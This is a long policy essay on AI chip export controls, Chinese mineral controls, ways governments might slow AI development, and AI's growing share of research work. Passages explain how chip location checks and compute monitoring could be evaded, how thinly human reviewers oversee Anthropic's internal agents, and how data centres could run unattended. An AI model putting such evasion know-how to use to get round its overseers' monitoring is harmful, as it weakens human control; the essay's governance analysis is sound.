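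Some of the banned minerals reached the United States through other countries. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined. Both countries mine little antimony, so much of it probably came from China.

China's licensing of seven rare earths, which began in April 2025, did much more damage. Its exports of rare-earth magnets in May were 74% lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it had run short of them. The United States had meanwhile restricted exports of chip-design software to China, but lifted those restrictions in July after China agreed to speed up its licences. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, also linked the return of the H20 to the rare-earth talks. In October China announced much broader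 controls. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce, under which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklists to thousands of subsidiaries.

China has extended its side of the truce only briefly. The October 2025 controls are paused until 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States remains suspended until 27 January. Exporters still need licences, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on sales to American military users remains in place.

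The rare-earth controls were the most successful of these measures by Drezner's definition, although they did not visibly slow AI hardware. China used them to threaten car factories, and so regained access to design software and some chips.

### Did the chip controls buy time or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the chip controls point to the gap in computing power between Huawei and Nvidia. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, calculated in December 2025 that Huawei's accelerators would provide 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's that year and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. On this view, the controls have gained the United States several years, and the leaks are a reason to enforce them better.

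Critics reply that the controls created customers for Huawei. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called the controls a failure in 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Nvidia had an interest in selling more, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. Before 2022, a Chinese company had little reason to choose a slower chip with poorer software. Now Chinese engineers write code for Huawei's chips, and China requires chipmakers that add capacity to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers.

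Supporting the first claim would require knowing how much Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and how much better their models would have been. The 19% estimate is a rough answer to only the first question. Beijing's treatment of the H200 complicates the estimate, since China might have limited imports anyway once Huawei had chips to sell.

Judging the second claim requires knowing how fast Chinese suppliers would have grown without the controls. Revenue at Naura, China's largest maker of chip tools, doubled between 2022 and 2024, but it had grown about 2.4 times between 2020 and 2022. Beijing had set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and American sanctions on Huawei in 2019 had already frightened Chinese buyers. The 2022 controls may have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed, but Naura's sales alone can't show whether they did.

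The two claims can also both be true, at different times. Suppose the controls cut China's computing capacity to a fraction f of what it would have been, and the push for domestic chips then makes that capacity grow faster than it otherwise would, by a rate g each year. China catches up with where it would have been after

t = ln(1/f) / ln(1 + g) years

If the controls leave China with a quarter of the capacity, that takes about 15 years when g is 10%, six years when it is 25%, and about three and a half when it is 50%. Nobody has measured g. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2030 could reasonably accept a six-year delay even if it leaves China stronger in 2035, while someone who expects slower progress might not.

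The lost revenue is smaller than it looked in 2025, when Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips it could not deliver. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that the limits on rented computing would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were waiting. This is true only while chips are scarce. If demand for chips slumped, the loss of Chinese customers would matter again, and by then many might not come back.

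### Does a chokepoint lose force once a government uses it?

The Tony Blair Institute paper *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) advises governments to hold a chokepoint in reserve as a deterrent instead of using it routinely. Farrell and Newman had already warned about overuse and about how targeted states respond. When a government uses a chokepoint, everyone who depends on it has a reason to find another supplier, and their governments become willing to pay for one.

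China's rare-earth controls almost immediately prompted other governments to invest in alternative supplies. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, which protects it if Chinese producers cut theirs. Later that year the United States, Australia and Japan backed a gallium plant in Western Australia that should produce about 100 tonnes a year, roughly a tenth of the world's supply. Such projects take years, however, and threatening to cut off supplies still works until they open. China won its largest concessions in late 2025, after it had already restricted rare-earth supplies that spring.

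The speed at which a chokepoint weakens depends mainly on how long it takes to develop a replacement. New gallium plants take a few years to set up and need a price guarantee. China may not have its own EUV machine until the mid-2030s, so the Dutch restrictions on ASML have lost little force since they began. Control over finished accelerators has weakened faster because buyers could smuggle them, rent them or accept a slower domestic chip.

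Pausing a ban can also weaken a chokepoint. American buyers can import Chinese gallium until late January and store any surplus, since gallium, unlike helium, keeps for years. They used about 20 tonnes in 2024, which would cost $20 million at $1,000 a kilogram. A single large buyer, or the US government, could pay for a year's stock, and a renewed ban would then pose very little threat.

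## Where else could AI development be slowed or stopped, and would it work?

Export controls affect which countries get the best chips, but not what a developer does with chips it already has. A government that wanted to slow AI development at home, or everywhere, would need another intervention point, a place in the supply chain where a deliberate act can slow, stop or steer development. Most proposals focus on compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is easier to govern than the other inputs because of four properties:

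- Detectability: a large cluster of AI chips fills whole buildings and uses as much electricity as a town, so outsiders can find it.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips and measure their speed.
- Supply chain concentration: very few companies make the chips and the machines behind them.

The paper rates compute high on all four properties. Algorithms score low on detectability and excludability because anyone can easily copy a published method. Talent scores low on quantifiability, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may control people.

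### Does compute still have these properties?

The largest clusters have become easier to find. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that used more than 25 megawatts. By the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana had more than 20 times as much computing capacity. Small clusters are another matter. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing sets its limit at about 760 H100s. At 10.2 kilowatts for each server of eight chips, they would use

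760 / 8 × 10.2 ≈ 970 kilowatts

before cooling, which would not look unusual in an industrial building. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing.

Developers may be able to combine such sites. Chips in a training run normally exchange updates at every step, so they need very fast connections. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. It reduced communication about 500-fold in their tests on small models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing improvements to these methods. But a developer that wanted 100,000 H100s would need about 130 sites with 760 chips each, and would struggle to keep them all secret.

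Withholding chips can prevent a developer from training a frontier model, but it can hardly prevent people from using one that is already on their disks. Barnett estimates that training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it.

Quantifiability has suffered most. Inspectors can still count chips and operations, but the count says less about what a model can do. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 10²⁶ operations today and the factor is g, an equally good model will need only 10²⁵ after

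t = ln(10) / ln(g) years

That is about two years if g is 3, and seven months if it is 60. Developers can also adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Developers can also improve results by spending more compute on running a model. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of attempts, and a computer can check the answers. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

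1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A limit on training would not capture this improvement. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that limits on running models would weaken over time too, because more efficient methods would reduce the compute needed for dangerous uses. Barnett gives a reason to be less concerned: if such uses need a lot of compute, they will be possible only on large clusters, which governments can monitor anyway.

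Supply chain concentration has changed least, because new accelerators still depend on ASML and TSMC. This helps a government track new chips but does little about the millions already installed. Compute is still the easiest input to control when someone wants to train a new frontier model, but restricting it is a poor way to control models that already exist.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

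OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their cloud suppliers could switch off most of their computing at short notice. Nobody could do the same to Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, which run their own data centres. As a milder measure, cloud companies could check who their customers are, who owns them and how much compute they use, and report the largest users to the government.

The November 2026 rule makes such checks a condition for supplying chips, but only to keep computing capacity from certain foreign companies. It covers companies from Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA. The rule also applies to chips already abroad, according to National Law Review. A data centre needs authorisation to start renting them to such a company above the limit, even through an intermediary. If the data centre can't or won't identify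 its customers, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping.

A court may strike down the rule if it is challenged. BIS, which issued it, had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal powers. Congress has not passed that bill, and WilmerHale says it is unclear whether existing law authorises the whole rule. The rule also does not limit how much compute an American developer may rent, so a domestic slowdown would need a separate law.

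Enforcement has also been slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department spent months investigating before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. A customer that expected such an investigation would have had plenty of time to move its work to another provider.

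### Location checks and other controls in the chips

A location check can help find chips that have left their approved data centre. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so to fool the server they would have to extract the chip's key and answer from somewhere nearer.

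American law may soon require something like this. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). On 3 December, a Senate committee chairman gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet voted on the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

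Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are. Barnett wants a stronger mechanism that nobody can turn off and that stops a chip from working if its location can't be verified.

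Informants could find some of the chips that trackers miss. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information.

Tracking would gradually cover most of the world's capacity, but many chips would remain untracked. If every new chip had carried a tracker since the start of 2026 and total capacity kept tripling each year, only about 11% of capacity would be untracked by the end of 2027. That 11% would still be most of the chips sold by the end of 2025, and more than twice what the five leading American laboratories were using at that time.

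Location checks don't limit how a chip is used. Sastry and colleagues discuss mechanisms that would, such as capping how many chips can connect to one another or requiring several parties to approve a large training run. They caution that some of these still need fundamental research. The mechanisms would also have to resist attacks by governments that physically possess the chips. A flaw in a remote shutdown system could let an attacker disable computers at hospitals and banks as well as at an AI laboratory.

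### Licences and limits on training

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶. Developers above these thresholds must assess or disclose certain risks, but neither law requires them to get permission before training.

A licensing system would require developers to get permission before large training runs. Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating development as well as use, because regulators can't find every copy of a model once it exists, and thieves could steal a model that its developer never released. A large training run takes months and needs thousands of chips, so a regulator would have a chance to intervene before the model is finished. But the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold for a license as training became cheaper,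 which would bring more universities and small companies under the rules. High compliance costs could also protect the largest developers from competitors.

Most current proposals in the United States don't go as far as licensing. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Lau and colleagues describe the Democrats' planned changes to a bill called the FRONTIER Act. These would require more reports of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. The government could then keep a model off the market, but its developer might still use it internally to build the next one.

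A national limit would also leave foreign developers free to continue. A year's pause in the United States could end American companies' lead, even if Chinese developers slowed down because they had no new American models to copy.

### Building permits and electricity

Local authorities and grid operators can delay data centres without any law on AI. A pause in approvals, such as the one in Texas in August 2026, stops only projects that still need approval, so data centres already in operation continue to run. A 2025 Texas law gives the state's grid operator a more immediate power to cut electricity to large new users in an emergency, but the law is meant to prevent blackouts.

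Delaying new capacity in one region does little to slow the whole field. Suppose a state was due to receive 15% of the world's new AI capacity in a year, and half of that was delayed until the next year. If the world's capacity would otherwise have tripled that year from 1 to 3, it would reach 2.85 instead, which puts the field about 17 days behind. Developers could shorten that delay by building elsewhere or generating their own electricity. Many regions would have to act together to cause a delay of months.

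The federal government is making such delays harder to impose. On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed a law that gives opponents less time to challenge energy and infrastructure projects on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and reduces courts' power to block construction. It also answers a common local objection by requiring new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply, according to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026). But opposition may continue, since more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November's elections.

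### Government contracts and orders against one company

A government can also refuse to buy from a developer, or buy only on certain conditions. Few governments buy enough for this to matter. The United Kingdom accounts for about 3% of global cloud demand, according to Sim and colleagues, and its government for only part of that. Customers also find it hard to leave their provider, and fewer than 1% of British cloud customers switch each year.

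In early 2026, the Pentagon tried to use its position as a customer as leverage in a dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked these measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

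The government wanted Anthropic to accept military uses of its models, so the case does not test whether an attempt to slow AI would work. But it shows how little one customer's business matters to a fast-growing developer. Anthropic's defence contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.25% of the $81 billion in annualized revenue the company had reached by November. The label could have done more damage if cloud companies, to protect their own military contracts, had stopped supplying Anthropic.

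In a second case, US officials restricted access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 went off the market the same month it was introduced. The officials appear to have been concerned mainly about what the models could do, since Nolan reports that they compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with the restricted models and judged it similar. If so, an order against Anthropic alone could not keep that level of ability off the market for long. Anthropic itself released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

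Orders like these take effect faster than almost anything else a government can do, and the government can withdraw them just as quickly. They have little effect on the field because the targeted company's competitors can carry on. A government could also use them to punish a developer for being too cautious, as Anthropic's supporters accused the Pentagon of doing.

### A treaty that tracks and caps chips

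An agreement among governments could cover the whole field. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would probably cause human extinction. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 used. Clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in monitored data centres. Governments would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes training more efficient.

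These limits fit together. If 16 H100s each ran at 40% of their rated speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, reaching 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ / (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could therefore not break the training limit quickly.

Better methods could still make the limit useless. Such a cluster could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ today, or 500 times as many. If better methods cut that number threefold each year, it would take about six years to fall to what the cluster can perform in a year. If they cut it 60-fold each year, it would take about 18 months. This is why the draft restricts research, although that may be its hardest part to enforce. Barnett, who also works at MIRI and helped write the draft, suggests keeping track of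 leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. That might work while few people can advance the frontier, but it would intrude seriously on their lives, and it would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Governments would also have to trust one another's inspections. A country might hoard chips before the treaty took effect, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But AI models are harder to account for than missiles because they can be copied. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one disk, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. The treaty would therefore work much better if it took effect before anyone trained a dangerous model.

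Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how reversible each would be. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the release of a dangerous model. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips, and four are reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspections. The ratings are the judgement of one researcher, whose organisation wants a halt. But they give even a government that does not want to stop development now a reason to take cheap early steps, such as recording where chips go.

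### Would threats of sabotage deter a race?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI, argue that states will restrain one another even without a treaty. If one state seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and expecting this would discourage any state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading powers are already in this position.

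The argument starts from the premise that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. That premise is plausible for a government that believes superintelligence is near. Other governments may see AI mainly as a source of economic growth, and they would be unlikely to risk a war to stop a rival's next AI model.

The threatened state must also recognise the project in time. It can see a huge data centre from a satellite, but probably not a new training method or a team of AI systems doing research on existing chips. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). False alarms matter as much as missed projects. Suppose one large training run in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence services flag 90% of those but also 10% of ordinary runs. The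 share of flagged runs that are real bids is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

A state that acted on every warning would attack an ordinary project about two times out of three.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also assume that sabotage would be relatively easy and that states could keep it limited. They describe a ladder of responses from spying and covert interference to military attack, and recommend that states agree in advance on what would trigger each step. But the state under attack may not accept these limits. It might retaliate elsewhere, or conclude that it had to finish developing its AI first. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate after it, whereas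 under MAIM a state has to attack first, based on uncertain intelligence about what its rival is about to do.

Finally, the damage must last long enough to matter. If an attack removed 3% of the world's AI computing capacity while the total was tripling each year, capacity would return to its previous level in about ten days. The targeted project would lose more, but its developer could keep copies of the weights in several places and rent other chips. The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres caused no visible delay to frontier AI, but they were not an attempt to stop an AI project, so they are only a rough guide.

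An attack can strengthen the programme it targets. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq responded by turning a hesitant nuclear effort into a secret and much better funded weapons programme. A state that expected sabotage could spread its computing among hidden sites, which would make deterrence and a later treaty harder.

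Fear of sabotage may still make governments more cautious, and Barnett thinks a treaty would need a credible threat behind it, including military force in extreme cases. But MAIM is much weaker as a substitute for a treaty, because it depends on rivals correctly judging each other's secret projects, which they all have strong reasons to hide.

All of this concerns action by governments. Violence against researchers, executives or anyone else is a crime, whatever its motive. The evidence on replaceability also gives no reason to expect violence to stop a technology from being developed, since research areas continued after leading scientists died and AI laboratories stayed at the frontier after leading researchers left.

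### The intervention points compared

The fastest measures mostly affect one company or one group of customers. Slowing the whole field would require at least the United States and China to cooperate, which would probably take years to negotiate. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Intervention point | Who controls it | How soon it acts | How it leaks | Whom else it harms | Can it be reversed? |
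|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer checks | Cloud companies, under government rules | Weeks to months | Shell companies, orders split among providers, privately owned chips | Legitimate foreign customers | Yes, quickly |
| Location checks on chips | Chip designers and the US government | One to three years, as new chips outnumber old ones | Older chips, stolen keys | Foreign buyers, and all users if the system has a flaw | Mostly, if software can turn it off |
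| Training licences and limits | National governments | Months, once a law exists | Cheaper methods, foreign developers | Universities and small companies | Yes, by changing the law |
| Permits and grid connections | Local and national authorities, grid operators | One year or more | Other regions, on-site power | Builders and local suppliers | Yes, but the lost building time remains |
| Contracts and orders against one company | One government | Days | Competitors | The company's customers | Yes, by the government or a court |
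| Treaty on chips and training | The United States, China and other states | Years to negotiate, then months | Hidden chips, secret research, better methods | Researchers and other users of large clusters | Yes, if the chips remain intact |
| State sabotage | Rival governments | At once, if carried out | Backups, other sites, hidden projects | Workers, neighbours and cloud customers, and everyone if it leads to war | No |

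## Does dependence on people shrink as AI does more of the work?

Several of these intervention points work only because developers need people. Researchers can refuse to build a model, construction workers can strike, and chip-plant staff can bargain over profits. As AI systems take over more of the work, these groups may lose some of that power, though at different speeds. AI already does a large part of the research at the leading laboratories. It does less of the work of running a company or a data centre, and chip plants and power lines still need human workers.

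### What the laboratories measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

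Anthropic based these figures on its own models' ratings of Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the models consistently overrate Claude's part, 26% is too high, but the steep rise since February would probably remain.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code, for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much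 work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day that an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as a day it spends solving the problem.

OpenAI's figures on human help are more useful. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention over half the time. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Agents did very little high-level planning. But they have made researchers less dependent on one another. Fewer people now attend the sessions where OpenAI's teams help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

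### Why the remaining human work sets the pace

A task that Claude leads still takes human time, because somebody has to write the instruction, supervise the work and decide what to do with the result. Even if that time fell to zero, the other tasks would limit the gain. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest continues at its old pace, then

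speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI instantly does 26 days of the work in a 100-day project, the project takes 74 days and runs 100 / 74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If supervision takes a tenth as long as the automated work used to, it adds 2.6 days, so the project takes 76.6 days and runs 1.31 times as fast.

Anthropic's actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the work it does not lead. Suppose the 64% of work at AL3 goes 1.5 times as fast and the last 10% does not speed up. With the same allowance for supervision, the project then takes about 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8. The 1.5 is a guess, but the result fits Anthropic's assessment. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

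The amount of code has grown much more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More lines do not necessarily mean more progress, and people still have to check them. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

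Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of tasks. Researchers may be able to change the mix, for example by running many cheap experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing capacity, the greatest possible speed-up is

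(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ at zero, this is the same limit as Amdahl's. The last column below uses Tadepalli's value of 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is instantaneous | If AI is instantaneous and tasks can partly replace one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 | 35 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 370 |

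The bottom-right figure assumes unlimited computing capacity, which no laboratory has, so it is not a forecast. But the table shows why research could be very fast even if people still do a small share of the work, and why having AI do a quarter of the work is not enough to reach that speed.

### Engineering and judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that suggests which tasks people will keep doing longest. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

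The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and given up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

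Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem was not unique to Claude, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released stronger models. It is also unclear how much originality a frontier laboratory needs from its staff. Much of its work is improving a score that a computer can check, and agents have beaten human experts at some such tasks.

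AI's judgement seems to be improving too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's research decisions with those of the company's human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Choosing a good next step is easier than planning months of work, so this result does not contradict the two rejections.

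### Can AI research speed itself up?

Better models help researchers build still better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback loop would make progress accelerate even if a laboratory hired nobody and bought no more chips. Their condition multiplies three effects:

(return to research effort) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI from better methods) > 1

They estimate the first at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The second therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, which means each additional point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

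To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, and by April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, cites its own research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from such surveys in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

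Tadepalli reaches a less reassuring result. In his model, research accelerates by itself only if AI systems take over new tasks fast enough and get more work out of each chip fast enough. He finds that the first condition probably holds and the second is borderline. Progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations. The papers are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been so far, while Tadepalli extrapolates recent trends. The most important quantity in each paper cannot yet be measured well.

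In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over the last research tasks. Progress can still accelerate, because the share of tasks left to people shrinks quickly enough to stop holding back the rest. A laboratory could therefore need some people for a long time without their number limiting its pace.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Automated researchers need computing capacity to test their ideas. If they can compensate for a shortage by choosing experiments more carefully, research could speed up on existing chips. Tadepalli leaves this question out of his model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer it with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They examined how each company's mix of computing and staff changed as prices changed:

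ln(K / H) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

K is the computing used for research, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of computing. The elasticity σ is 2 if companies use 2% more computing per employee when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes computing and researchers good substitutes.

They then repeated the calculation, this time measuring computing by how many experiments near the size of a leading model each company could run, because a discovery about small models may not hold for large ones. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other.

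The results differ because computing became much cheaper, but the largest models grew even faster than prices fell. As the price per calculation dropped, companies bought far more computing, as they would if it could replace staff. But the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages and companies kept paying it, which is consistent with having no alternative.

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten while computing stays the same, and both have equal weight in the constant-elasticity formula. Research effort rises 4.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, but does not rise at all if it is zero.

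The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. A later Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, put experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs at 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not change the elasticity, but variation over time would. One reason to distrust the higher elasticity estimate is that, if it were right, accounting for the size of leading models should not have changed it. OpenAI also expects computing to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Agents can probably stretch the existing supply of chips for a while, but they seem unlikely to manage without new ones for long.

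### Running a company and its data centres

AI could take over much of a developer's office work, such as sales, accounting and contracts, for the same reasons that it can write code. But Delaware law, under which OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be human. A company could in principle shrink to a small board that approves its AI systems' proposals, although a government could require more human involvement.

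Supervision is another human job that companies can reduce. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to Mint. Software checks their actions and flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, but people see only about 50 of the most serious cases. If each flagged record took ten minutes to read, Anthropic would need about 420 full-time staff to read them all. It could afford to hire them, so it is choosing to use few human reviewers.

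Data centres need few people for routine operation. During 54 days of training described in Meta's Llama 3 paper, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times, and software handled all but three of the interruptions without substantial help from staff. In 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of comparable ones on land, perhaps because the container held dry nitrogen and nobody bumped into the equipment.

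Those were ordinary servers, cooled by the sea and powered from the shore. An AI data centre has pumps, transformers and liquid cooling that need maintenance. If 9% of accelerators failed each year, the highest rate that Meta's figures suggest, an unattended data centre would still have half of them working after about seven years. A failed pump or transformer could shut down a whole hall long before that.

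### What an AI system would need to maintain itself

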